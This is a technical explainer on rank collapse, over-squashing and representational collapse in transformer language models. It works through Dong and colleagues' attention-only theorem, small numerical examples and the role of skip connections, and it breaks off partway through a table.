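# Rank collapse and over-squashing: limits on how transformers keep tokens distinct

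## How a transformer represents tokens, and how differences between them can be lost

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represents each token as a list of numbers, and updates these lists in a series of layers. Every layer mixes information from other tokens into each token's list. This mixing lets the network interpret a word using its context, but it also makes the lists more similar. Once two lists are similar enough, the network can barely tell their tokens apart.

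Researchers distinguish three losses of this kind. In *rank collapse*, the vectors for all tokens in a sequence approach the same vector as the number of layers grows. In *over-squashing*, the network's final vector becomes very insensitive to a particular input token. In *representational collapse*, the final vectors of two different sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. There are theorems about each, under different assumptions, and the simplest ones leave out several parts of working language models.

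### The parts of a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Most language models now use only the decoder, which is one half of the original design. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the decoder component by component.

The model starts from a table with one row of $d$ numbers for every token in its vocabulary. In the original transformer $d$ was 512; current models often use several thousand. A token's row is its first token vector. Stacking the vectors of $n$ tokens as rows gives the $n \times d$ token matrix $X$. Each layer turns one such matrix into another of the same size.

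Attention does the mixing. Three learned matrices turn each token vector into a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token $j$ and divides by the square root of the key's length, which gives a score $s_{ij}$. A function named softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

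The weights for token $i$ are positive and sum to 1, because exponentials are positive and the denominator is the sum of all the numerators. The weights for all tokens form a matrix $P$, called a row-stochastic matrix, with one row per receiving token. The new content for token $i$ is the sum of all value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens at once, this is $PV$, where the rows of $V$ are the value vectors.

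Each such unit is called a head. A layer runs several heads in parallel (eight in the original transformer), each with its own learned matrices, and another matrix combines their outputs into vectors of length $d$. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that averaging over positions reduces "effective resolution" and that using several heads counteracts this loss.

The layer then adds its input back to the output of attention. This addition is the skip connection. Next comes the MLP, two learned matrices with a nonlinear function between them, which processes each token vector separately and in the same way, followed by a second skip connection. With $h$ counting the heads and $W_h$ standing for the value and output matrices of head $h$ multiplied together, a whole layer reads

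$$Z = X + \sum_h P_h\,\mathrm{norm}(X)\,W_h, \qquad X_{\text{next}} = Z + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(Z)).$$

The function norm is layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a workable range. The classical version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a token vector's $d$ coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) notes that most open-weight language models released after 2023 instead use RMSNorm, which rescales without subtracting the mean. Both versions act on each token vector separately and don't subtract an average across tokens, so they don't remove what the tokens have in common.

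A decoder also has a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero, so every entry of $P$ above the diagonal is zero. Some recent models restrict attention further. Olmo 3, an open model, has three layers that limit attention to a window of 4,096 tokens for every layer of full attention. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) uses Olmo 3's layout in its experiments.

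Without a mask, attention doesn't account for the order of tokens, so shuffling the inputs only shuffles the outputs. Positional encodings add information about order. The original transformer added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to each token vector, whereas RoPE, which is now common, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on position. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) explains that the score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them, and that the rotation doesn't change the vectors' lengths. Models often apply RoPE only partially. According to *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 keeps only a quarter of the rotation frequencies in its full-attention layers.

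To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last token's final vector by an output matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry, then applies softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. It uses the last token because the causal mask gives only that position access to the entire text. Information from earlier tokens can therefore affect the prediction only through this one vector, even when the prompt is a hundred thousand tokens long.

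### Attention as averaging

In a small example without a mask, three tokens have the vectors (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and each value vector equals its token vector. Each token's attention weight is 0.5 on itself and 0.25 on each of the others. The second token then becomes 0.25 × (0, 0) + 0.5 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4) = (2, 1).

| Token | Weights on tokens 1, 2, 3 | Input | After one step | After two steps |
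|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.25, 1.25) |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | (4, 0) | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.25) |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | (0, 4) | (1, 2) | (1.25, 1.5) |

The inputs are the corners of a triangle, and the outputs lie inside it. With these weights, every distance between two tokens shrinks to a quarter at each step. More generally, a head's output can never leave the convex hull of its value vectors, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) stressed this in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*. They also pointed out that scores are normally close to zero before training, so an untrained head's output is close to the plain mean of its value vectors.

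Such mixing cannot increase the largest distance between any two tokens, but it can increase other measures of spread, such as variance. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) is therefore too broad in describing it as only able to reduce the spread of the vectors. If four tokens have the values 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the third attends almost entirely to the fourth, the result is close to 0, 0, 1 and 1, which has a higher variance. The value matrix can also stretch what averaging has shrunk. If it had multiplied everything by 4 in the table's example, the distances after one step would have been the same as at the start, although the tokens' vectors would still have pointed in more similar directions.

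A complete transformer is not confined to the triangle. *Settling* (2026) states that nonlinear transformations over several layers can map such averages to a set of outputs that is no longer convex. The skip connection alone changes the example considerably. Adding the inputs back after the first step gives (1, 1), (6, 1) and (1, 6), so the first two tokens are now 5 apart. They were 4 apart before the layer and would have been 1 apart without the addition. In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) write that the skip connection keeps tokens apart, and that if it is weakened enough, attention averages the tokens repeatedly until they converge.

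### Matrix rank and closeness

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. Rank does not measure how close the rows are to each other. A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because the second row is twice the first, although the two rows are clearly different. A matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.001) has rank 2, the highest possible for its size, even though its rows are almost equal.

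The term "rank collapse" describes what happens to the token matrix in the limit of many layers. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that in networks made only of attention, under a condition on the weights and the input, the token matrix converges doubly exponentially in the number of layers to a matrix of identical rows, which has rank 1 if it is non-zero. The rank doesn't have to fall before the limit. In the three-token example, it stays at 2 after any number of steps because the matrix of weights is invertible, even though the tokens lie within a hundred-thousandth of one another after ten steps.

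What shrinks is the deviation. Dong and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $x$ is the single row that, subtracted from every token, leaves the smallest remainder. If one measures size in the ordinary Euclidean way, $x$ is the average token vector. The deviation is zero exactly when all tokens are equal.

Other papers put different quantities under the same heading. Following earlier work, *KiteNorm* (2026) uses the average cosine between tokens, with expectations taken over random initial weights; it is 1 when all token vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) compares the token matrix with its mean row, and there 1 means exact collapse. Hofmann and Mäder subtract the mean token and compute the stable rank of the remainder, its total squared size divided by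 the squared size of its largest component. This graded version of rank equals 1 when the remainder lies along one direction and grows with the number of directions it spans. Applied to the example, the measures come apart:

| Measure | Input | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between tokens 2 and 3 | 5.66 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Cosine between tokens 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
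| Rank of the token matrix | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stable rank after subtracting the mean | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The stable rank stays the same because the deviation shrinks without changing shape. *KiteNorm* found that the common measures behave alike in the networks it tested, but a theorem about one measure does not carry over to the others.

### Two comparisons

In rank collapse, the vectors of tokens within one sequence become more alike as depth grows, whereas in representational collapse, the last-token vectors of two different sequences become more alike as the sequences get longer, with the number of layers fixed. In *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing*, Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues (2026) similarly divide the literature into problems of depth and problems of "width", by which they roughly mean sequence length, not the vector size $d$.

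Neither effect implies the other. All tokens of one sequence might end near (1, 1) and all tokens of another near (5, 0). Each sequence has then collapsed internally, but the model can still easily tell the two apart. Conversely, the tokens within each of two long sequences can remain widely scattered while the two last tokens agree to five decimal places. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved a result of the second kind for a sequence and a copy with its last token repeated once more, assuming that the influence of position fades with distance.

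Over-squashing, which the same paper analyses, also concerns the last token, but it involves an infinitesimal change to one input vector in a sequence of fixed length. It is measured by the derivative of the final last-token vector with respect to that input. This derivative can grow even as the tokens become indistinguishable. In the three-token example, with the attention weights held fixed, a small shift of token 1 moves token 3 by 0.25 of the shift after one step, by 0.31 after two, and by a third in the limit. With $n$ tokens and equal weights, the limit would be $1/n$, which is small only if the sequence is long.

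### Equal, close and unused

Different inputs can produce exactly equal vectors. Suppose a model uses RoPE and no special start token, and its input is a single token repeated $n$ times. All value vectors in the first layer are then the same, so any weighted average of them is that same vector. The same holds in every later layer. The final vector is therefore identical for $n = 5$ and $n = 500$, and no choice of weights would let the model count the repetitions. With a start token, the vectors can differ. Exact equality is otherwise exceptional. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts have different last-token vectors with probability 1 when the initial weights are drawn at random, and that this remains true after any finite number of training steps. The paper's proof sketch separates prompts that differ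 only in length by using a position vector added to the input, which RoPE does not provide.

The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues sets no minimum distance between last-token vectors, so it does not contradict the result of Barbero and colleagues. The distances can approach zero without reaching it, as the numbers 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do, at least until a computer rounds the vectors to the same stored value. The step from the final vector to the probabilities is continuous, so vectors near enough to each other give nearly the same prediction. How near they must be depends on the model, because large output weights can magnify a small gap.

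A large difference between vectors can also have no effect. If the output matrix scores some word by the second coordinate alone, then (1, 0) and (5, 0) give that word the same score, although they are 4 apart. Something similar seems to happen when models count. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) prompted Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to count how often "apple" occurs in a list of ten apples, and it output 8 every time. But a linear probe, a simple regression fitted to the model's internal vectors, recovered the right number from the last-token vector at every layer after the embedding. The probe was fitted on only thirteen prompts of repeated words, and in all of them the count was also the length of the list, so it may have detected length rather than count.

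Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, varied passage length and distracting words independently of the count, and probes still recovered the count almost perfectly from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The directions that carried the count were nearly perpendicular to the rows of the output matrix that score digits, with cosines of at most 0.032. But Garcia's main probes averaged the vectors at the counted words, so they don't show how much of the count had reached the last token. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) provides some of that evidence for larger models. In six open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, a linear readout recovered the running count from the final prompt token at every depth probed. A wrong count is therefore weak evidence that two last-token vectors have collapsed, unless someone has also measured the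 distance between them.

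## Rank collapse in networks made only of attention

Without skip connections, MLPs and normalisation, a transformer is a stack of attention layers, each of which replaces the token vectors with weighted averages of them, multiplied by learned matrices. Dong and colleagues studied such stacks to isolate the effect of averaging. They found that once the tokens are fairly close together, each layer reduces their deviation from a common vector to at most a constant times the cube of its previous value. With a constant of 1, a deviation of 0.1 would fall to at most 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two.

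Only the attention term of the full layer formula remains, without normalisation:

$$X_{\text{next}} = \sum_h P_h X W_h.$$

Many implementations also add bias vectors to the values and outputs. These add the same vector to every token, so they don't change the deviation.

### The theorem

Dong and colleagues measure the size of a matrix $M$ by

$$\|M\|_{1,\infty} = \sqrt{\|M\|_1\,\|M\|_\infty}.$$

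The norm $\|M\|_1$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any column of $M$, and $\|M\|_\infty$ is the largest such sum in any row. In a token matrix, a column sum runs over all tokens for one coordinate, and a row sum runs over all coordinates of one token.

Dong and colleagues call this a composite norm but point out that it is not a proper norm, because it violates the triangle inequality, which requires that the size of a sum never exceed the sum of the sizes. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) both have size $\sqrt2$. Their sum has rows (2, 1) and (1, 0) and size 3, which is more than $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$.

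The theorem for one head per layer uses the matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$, which combines the query and key matrices, and the length $d_{qk}$ of a query or key. Suppose that $\|W_{QK}\|_1\,\|W_V\|_{1,\infty} \le \beta$ in every layer, where $W_V$ is the value matrix. With $c = 4\beta/\sqrt{d_{qk}}$, the output $X^L$ after $L$ layers then satisfies

$$\|\mathrm{res}(X^L)\|_{1,\infty} \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\;\|\mathrm{res}(X)\|_{1,\infty}^{3^L}.$$

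The exponent $3^L$ reaches 81 after four layers. Because it grows exponentially with depth, Dong and colleagues call the convergence doubly exponential.

With $H$ heads per layer, $\beta$ must bound $\|W_{QK,h}\|_1\,\|W_h\|_{1,\infty}$ for every head, and $c$ becomes $4\beta H/\sqrt{d_{qk}}$. More heads therefore weaken the bound by a constant factor per layer but do not change the exponent $3^L$. The proof has to add up the contributions of the heads. Because the triangle inequality fails, it does this separately in the row-sum and column-sum norms and then recombines the results. For the recombination, $\beta$ should bound the product of weight norms in each of the two norms, which is a stronger condition than the theorem states.

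### Why each layer cubes the deviation

The proof starts by splitting every token vector into a common part $x$ and its own remainder $r_i$, so that token $i$ is $x + r_i$. The remainders are the rows of the deviation. Before division by $\sqrt{d_{qk}}$, the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$(x+r_i)^\top W_{QK}(x+r_j) = x^\top W_{QK}x + r_i^\top W_{QK}x + x^\top W_{QK}r_j + r_i^\top W_{QK}r_j.$$

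The terms $x^\top W_{QK}x$ and $r_i^\top W_{QK}x$ don't depend on $j$, so they shift all the scores of token $i$ by the same amount. This shift doesn't change the softmax output, because adding a number $b$ to every score multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $e^b$. Query and key biases don't change the argument.

The term $x^\top W_{QK}r_j$ depends on $j$ but is the same for every receiving token $i$. If it were the only term left, all tokens would use the same attention weights $q_1, \dots, q_n$ and receive the same average, so the collapse would be complete after a single layer.

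The rows of $P$ can therefore differ only because of $r_i^\top W_{QK}r_j$. This term contains the deviation twice, so halving the deviation makes it four times smaller.

To turn this into a bound, let $\rho$ be the length of the longest remainder, and let $\|W\|$ now stand for the largest factor by which a matrix $W$ can stretch a vector. After division by $\sqrt{d_{qk}}$, the last term lies between $-\eta$ and $\eta$, where

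$$\eta = \frac{\|W_{QK}\|\,\rho^2}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}.$$

Score changes within this range change one token's weights by at most $\eta$ in total, that is, $\sum_j |p_{ij} - q_j| \le \eta$. This follows from adding the changes to the scores gradually. At each moment, the weights' total rate of change equals the average distance of the score changes from their mean, which is at most half their range.

The output for token $i$ is then

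$$\sum_j p_{ij}(x+r_j)^\top W_V = \Big(x+\sum_j q_j r_j\Big)^{\!\top} W_V + \sum_j (p_{ij}-q_j)\,r_j^\top W_V.$$

The first part on the right is the same for all tokens, so only the second part can contribute to the new deviation. It is at most $\eta$ times the longest remainder times $\|W_V\|$, which gives

$$\rho_{\text{next}} \le \frac{\|W_{QK}\|\,\|W_V\|}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\,\rho^3.$$

Two of the three factors of $\rho$ come from the attention weights, and the third comes from the vectors that these weights multiply. With several heads, one can add up their contributions here because ordinary vector length obeys the triangle inequality.

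Repeating the step produces the exponents in the theorem. If one layer turns a deviation $r$ into at most $cr^3$, two layers give at most $c(cr^3)^3 = c^4r^9$ and three give at most $c^{13}r^{27}$. After $L$ layers, the exponent of $c$ is $1 + 3 + 9 + \dots + 3^{L-1} = (3^L-1)/2$.

Dong and colleagues instead estimate the last part in the composite norm, and *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) lists several gaps in the preprint of their proof. The preprint uses the inequality $e^t \le 1+2t$, which fails once $t$ exceeds about 1.26. Dong and colleagues confirmed that they had omitted the assumption that the last score term varies by at most 1 within a row. Another step bounds a column sum, which includes contributions from all tokens, by a quantity that reflects only the most affected token. In a counterexample with two tokens, the column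 sum is 4 and its supposed upper bound is 3. The derivation above avoids both problems because it treats each token separately and needs no limit on the scores. The gaps therefore affect the choice of norm and the constant, but the cubic rate holds.

The 2021 proof also assumes that every token can attend to every other, as *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) points out. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself while the last can attend to the whole sequence, so their attention weights differ even if all scores are equal. The argument also fails with RoPE, because $x^\top W_{QK}x$ then varies with the distance between the tokens and softmax no longer cancels it. Position vectors added to the input don't cause this problem, because they are part of $X$. The proof therefore fits encoders such as BERT, in which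 attention runs in both directions, better than it fits current decoders. Masked attention can still collapse, but more slowly.

### Faster than ordinary averaging

The result that repeated averaging makes things equal is much older. In 1977, Anthonisse and Tijms proved that products of row-stochastic matrices converge exponentially to a matrix with identical rows, under conditions that ensure enough mixing. Exponential convergence means that each further matrix removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining differences. In the three-token example with fixed weights, for instance, every step divided all distances by four.

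Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026) explain in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* that attention collapses rank faster because its matrices depend on the tokens they mix. As the tokens move closer together, their attention weights also become more alike, so the next layer removes a larger fraction of the remaining differences. By Dong and colleagues' rule of thumb, a thousandfold reduction takes about a dozen layers at the ordinary rate and two or three at the cubic rate. This holds only after the cubic bound has begun to shrink.

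A proof that ignores this dependence gets a weaker result. *Anti-Oversmoothing* bounds the deviation after one single-head layer for arbitrary scores of absolute value at most $\alpha$:

$$\|\mathrm{res}(X_{\text{next}})\|_F \le \sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\;\|W_V\|\,\|\mathrm{res}(X)\|_F.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The deviation appears only to the first power on the right-hand side, so stacking layers gives an ordinary exponential rate at best. The square root in the bound is never smaller than 1, so the bound guarantees shrinkage only if the value matrix makes vectors shorter. It does not capture the effect of averaging.

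Lapenna and colleagues found that the deviation is also cubed at each layer when softmax attention is replaced by a doubly stochastic variant, in which the columns of the attention matrix sum to 1 as well as the rows. Each token then gives out a total weight of 1, so no token can dominate the averages. They measured the deviation in the spectral norm, which is a true norm. However, their derivation replaces the attention matrix with a linear approximation for small scores, so the result is approximate and gives little information about sharp attention.

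### Two tokens in one dimension

For two tokens that are single numbers, $a$ and $-a$, one can compute the effect of a layer exactly. Let all weights equal 1, so that queries, keys and values are the tokens themselves. The first token's score is $a^2$ for itself and $-a^2$ for the other token. Its new value is

$$a\,\frac{e^{a^2}-e^{-a^2}}{e^{a^2}+e^{-a^2}} = a\tanh(a^2),$$

and the second token becomes $-a\tanh(a^2)$. For small $a$, $\tanh(a^2)$ is close to $a^2$, so the new value is close to $a^3$. For large $a$, $\tanh(a^2)$ is close to 1 and the layer changes almost nothing.

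The table follows the positive token through three layers. The middle column shows what would happen if every layer reused the first layer's attention weights.

| Layers | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.5, weights frozen | Start at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 1.9987 |
| 2 | 0.0018 | 0.030 | 1.9973 |
| 3 | 0.000000006 | 0.0073 | 1.9959 |

With frozen weights, each layer multiplies the value by 0.245, which is ordinary exponential decay. When the weights are recomputed, the factor itself falls from 0.245 to 0.015 and then to about 0.000003.

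The pair that starts at ±2 still collapses, because $\tanh(a^2)$ is always below 1. But each token puts 99.97 per cent of its attention weight on itself in the first layer, and the two approach each other so slowly that going from ±2 to ±1 takes more than a hundred layers. After that, five layers bring them within a billionth of each other. A network of ordinary depth would end before the tokens had moved noticeably closer.

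### When the bound has force

With $c = 4\beta/\sqrt{d_{qk}}$ as in the theorem, and $r$ for the initial deviation in the composite norm, one can rearrange the single-head bound as

$$c^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}}\,r^{3^L} = r\,(c\,r^2)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}}.$$

The right-hand side is the initial deviation multiplied by a power of $cr^2$. The bound shrinks with depth if $cr^2$ is below 1, but if $cr^2$ is above 1, it grows and soon rules out very little.

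| Layers | Power of $cr^2$ | Bound relative to start, $cr^2 = 0.9$ | Bound relative to start, $cr^2 = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.66 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.25 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.015 | 45 |
| 5 | 121 | 0.000003 | 102,000 |

Small weights alone are therefore not enough for the bound to guarantee collapse. Dong and colleagues state the single-head guarantee for inputs with small deviation and $4\beta < \sqrt{d_{qk}}$, but for several heads they give only the condition on the weights, $4\beta H < \sqrt{d_{qk}}$. If $c$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 2, the weights satisfy the condition, but $cr^2$ is 2 and the bound is useless. Conversely, the bound is still useful when $c$ is 10 if $r$ is 0.1, because $cr^2$ is then 0.1.

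The requirement is severe for realistic inputs, partly because the composite norm grows with both the number of tokens and the number of coordinates. Suppose 128 tokens have 768 coordinates each, and every entry of the deviation is 1 or −1. The absolute values in each column sum to 128 and those in each row sum to 768, so $r^2$, the product of these sums, is 98,304. The bound then shrinks only if $4\beta/\sqrt{d_{qk}}$ is below about 0.00001.

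Outputs can collapse even when this condition fails. Dong and colleagues call their estimate "rather pessimistic" and report that they saw outputs converge much more widely than it guarantees. In the two-token example, for instance, $c$ is 4 and the composite norm of the deviation is $a\sqrt2$, so the bound shrinks only if $a$ is below about 0.35. At $a = 0.5$, the bound allows the deviation to double in the first layer, from 0.71 to 1.41, but the deviation actually falls to 0.17. The token-by-token bound is tighter. It gives $a^3 = 0.125$ for the new value of $a$, close to the exact 0.122, and it shrinks for every $a$ below 1.

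### Large weights and sharp attention

The bound shrinks only when $\beta$ is small, so Alman and Song (2025), in *Only Large Weights (And Not Skip Connections) Can Prevent the Perils of Rank Collapse*, read the 2021 result to mean that a network needs skip connections or large weights to avoid rank collapse. Without skip connections, large weights are therefore necessary but not sufficient. For example, the pair at ±2 lies far outside the bound's range and still collapses eventually.

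Larger value weights can prevent the collapse. If the value weight in the two-token example is 2, one layer turns $a$ into $2a\tanh(a^2)$. The tokens then converge if $a$ starts below about 0.74 and move apart without limit if it starts above. For example, one layer takes 0.7 down to 0.64 and 0.8 up to 0.90. The token-by-token bound shrinks for $a$ below 0.71, which is close to the actual threshold of 0.74.

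Large query and key weights instead magnify the scores, so attention becomes sharp and each token draws almost everything from very few tokens. In the example, a query-key weight of 16 has the same effect on a pair at ±0.5 as a weight of 1 has on a pair at ±2, because the scores are equal. The tokens keep 99.9 per cent of their separation in the first layer, since each attends almost only to itself. But if every token attends sharply to the same token, they all receive nearly the same vector and collapse immediately.

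Wu and colleagues proved a result that covers part of this open case. They assume that the query and key matrices stay below some fixed size, however large, and that the products of the value matrices over the layers stay bounded too. Under full attention without normalisation, there is then a smallest attention weight $\epsilon > 0$ over all layers, and the deviation after $t$ layers is at most

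$$C(1-\epsilon)^t$$

for some constant $C$. This is only the ordinary exponential rate, but it requires no small initial deviation. The rate can be extremely slow, because sharp attention makes $\epsilon$ tiny. For the pair at ±2, $\epsilon$ is about 0.0003, so the guaranteed loss over a hundred layers is about 3 per cent. The example with value weight 2 violates the assumption on value matrices, since their product doubles at every layer.

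Sharp attention can also hinder training. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) treats excessively concentrated attention, called entropy collapse, as a separate failure from rank collapse. In the paper's experiments with a 60-layer BERT model, networks that started in either state failed to train.

### Trained networks without their skip connections

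To test the theory on real models, Dong and colleagues removed components from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, three language models from 2018 and 2019. They ran 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies, each 128 tokens long, through every version, using both untrained and trained weights. After each layer, they recorded the deviation as a share of the size of the whole token matrix. Without skip connections, this share fell rapidly towards zero in all three models, and keeping the MLPs did not seem to help.

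Dong and colleagues warn against reading too much into the MLP result. The MLPs had been trained on inputs that included the skip connection, and removing it gave them vectors very different from those they had learned to handle. The researchers expected slower convergence in a network retrained without skip connections. The same objection applies less strongly to the attention layers, whose queries and keys also depend on inputs changed by the removal. The experiment shows what happens when skip connections are removed from existing networks, but not whether a network could learn to keep its tokens distinct without them.

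The experiment also differs from the theorem because it measures the deviation as a share of the token matrix, while the theorem bounds the deviation itself. In the two-token example, the mean is zero, so the deviation makes up the whole matrix and its share stays at 100 per cent even as both tokens shrink to zero. A falling share shows that the tokens become alike relative to their size, which matters more if a later layer rescales them, but it doesn't confirm the cubic rate.

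*Anti-Oversmoothing* comes closer to testing the rate. It compares the deviation at each layer of DeiT-S, a 12-layer image model, with the fixed size of the network's original input. After the skip connections were removed from the trained model, the deviation fell at what the paper describes as an exponential rate, with or without the MLPs. This is slower than doubly exponential, but it doesn't contradict the 2021 theorem, which guarantees the faster rate only for small deviations and small weights. Still, the result gives no sign that a trained network reaches this regime within 12 layers.

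Lapenna and colleagues repeated the removal test on smaller transformers they had trained to classify news articles, handwritten digits, and photographs of cats and dogs. Without skip connections, the relative deviation dropped from the first layers on, with both softmax and doubly stochastic attention. They too removed the components only after training, and they leave training attention-only networks from scratch for future work.

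Dong and colleagues ran one small experiment in which the network had learned its task without skip connections. They trained a single layer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle of radius 0.3, predicting each next position from the correct current ones. After training, they repeatedly fed the layer its own output, which amounts to a deep network with the same weights in every layer. With neither skip connections nor an MLP, the two points converged instead of following their arcs. The convergence was clear with a hidden dimension of 32 but hardly visible at 128. They attribute the difference to the larger $\beta$ of wider networks at initialisation. That would fit the theorem, but an upper bound that loosens as $\beta$ grows cannot by itself explain why the actual convergence slowed.

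## What skip connections do and do not guarantee

Skip connections give the differences between tokens a route past the averaging. Whether these differences survive depends on what attention adds, because it can enlarge them, leave them alone or cancel them. With skip connections, but still without MLPs and normalisation, a layer reads

$$X_{\text{next}} = X + \sum_h P_h X W_h.$$

### Paths through the network

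Dong and colleagues treat the skip connection as one more head, whose attention matrix and weight matrix are both the identity. Two layers with one ordinary head each then give

$$X^2 = X + P^1XW^1 + P^2XW^2 + P^2P^1XW^1W^2,$$

where the superscripts number the layers. Each term is a path through the network, and its length is the number of layers in which it passes through an ordinary head. The first term skips both layers and has length 0.

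With $L$ layers and $H$ heads, there are $\binom{L}{k}H^k$ paths of length $k$: one chooses the $k$ layers that the path doesn't skip, and then one of $H$ heads in each. Without skip connections, all $H^L$ paths have length $L$. A network with six layers and two heads has 729 paths:

| Path length | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paths | 1 | 12 | 60 | 160 | 240 | 192 | 64 |

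About two-thirds of the paths have length 4 or more, so short paths can dominate only if each contributes much more than a long one. Dong and colleagues argue that it does, because each path resembles a single-head attention-only network and, by their theorem, the deviation of such networks falls rapidly with depth. They conclude that a network with skip connections behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks, as earlier work had found for ResNets, a family of image models.

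The theorem doesn't carry over directly to networks with skip connections, because its cubic rate depends on earlier layers having already made the tokens more similar. In these networks, the matrix $P^2$ in a long path comes from the full token matrix, whose deviation may not have shrunk. A long path may then lose the differences between tokens at the ordinary exponential rate, or hardly lose them.

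A path of length 1 through the sixth layer applies only one attention matrix to the input, but the model computes that matrix from the output of the first five layers, so a short path isn't quite a shallow network.

Dong and colleagues tested the paths on three tasks. They trained each transformer normally, then drew random paths of the same length, added up their outputs and normalised the sum. They predicted a label for each token from this sum alone, and repeated the procedure five times.

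| Task | Training data | Layers, heads, vector size | Accuracy of length-1 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise random binary labels | 500 sentences of 128 tokens | 6, 2, 250 | above 0.8 |
| Sort letters alphabetically | 1,000 sequences of 8 letters | 6, 2, 48 | above 0.6 |
| Decide which points lie on the convex hull | 10,000 sets of 10 points | 6, 3, 84 | above 0.65 |

Longer paths did little better than a naive classifier. The path of length 0 contained no useful information about the task, probably because it never combines information from different tokens. The gap between short and long paths was smaller on the convex-hull task because always guessing the more common class already gave a fair score.

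Dong and colleagues infer that the transformer relies "almost exclusively on short paths", but their experiment shows only that long paths predict little on their own. The output layer was trained on the sum of all paths, so a long path that is useless alone can still change the answer when added to the others. Removing the long paths and keeping the rest would have tested directly whether the model relies on them. The experiment also measured accuracy rather than deviation, so rank collapse is only one possible reason why the long paths predicted poorly.

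Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, applied a similar decomposition to the derivative of the output with respect to the input in stacks of MLP blocks. In untrained networks of 48 blocks, short paths accounted for most of the derivative's size. Weakening the blocks relative to the skip connection shifted the balance to even shorter paths and preserved more of the derivative's rank. The trade-off, according to Everett, is that a network that relies too heavily on its skip connections acts like a collection of separate layers that don't build on one another. These networks contain no attention, so the result concerns the rank of the derivative, not differences between tokens.

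### The lower bound of 2021

Dong and colleagues tried to extend their upper bound to networks with skip connections. For one head, a deviation of $r$ before a layer becomes at most $r + cr^3$ after it. This bound is always more than $r$, so it can never show that tokens converge, and Dong and colleagues call it vacuously large.

With skip connections, for any depth and any limit $\beta$ on the weights, however small, infinitely many choices of weights leave the final deviation at least as large as the initial one. The proof of this lower bound uses the path of length 0, which carries the input through unchanged. If everything the other paths add is orthogonal to the input, it can't cancel any of the input.

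Dong and colleagues' example sets all value weights to zero, so attention adds nothing and the network returns its input. The query and key matrices can still take any values, so infinitely many choices of weights fit this example, but none of these networks moves information between tokens. The bound shows that a deep attention network with skip connections need not collapse. It does not show whether networks with random or trained weights do, and they left a tight lower bound as an open problem.

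### Two tokens with a skip connection

The example with two tokens at $a$ and $-a$ shows what else can happen. The query and key weights are again 1, and $v$ is the value weight. Attention contributes $v\,a\tanh(a^2)$ to the first token, so with a skip connection its new value is

$$a_{\text{next}} = a\,(1 + v\tanh(a^2)).$$

The second token is always the negative of the first. The table follows the first token from a start at 0.5.

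| Layers | No skip connection, $v=1$ | Skip connection, $v=1$ | Skip connection, $v=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
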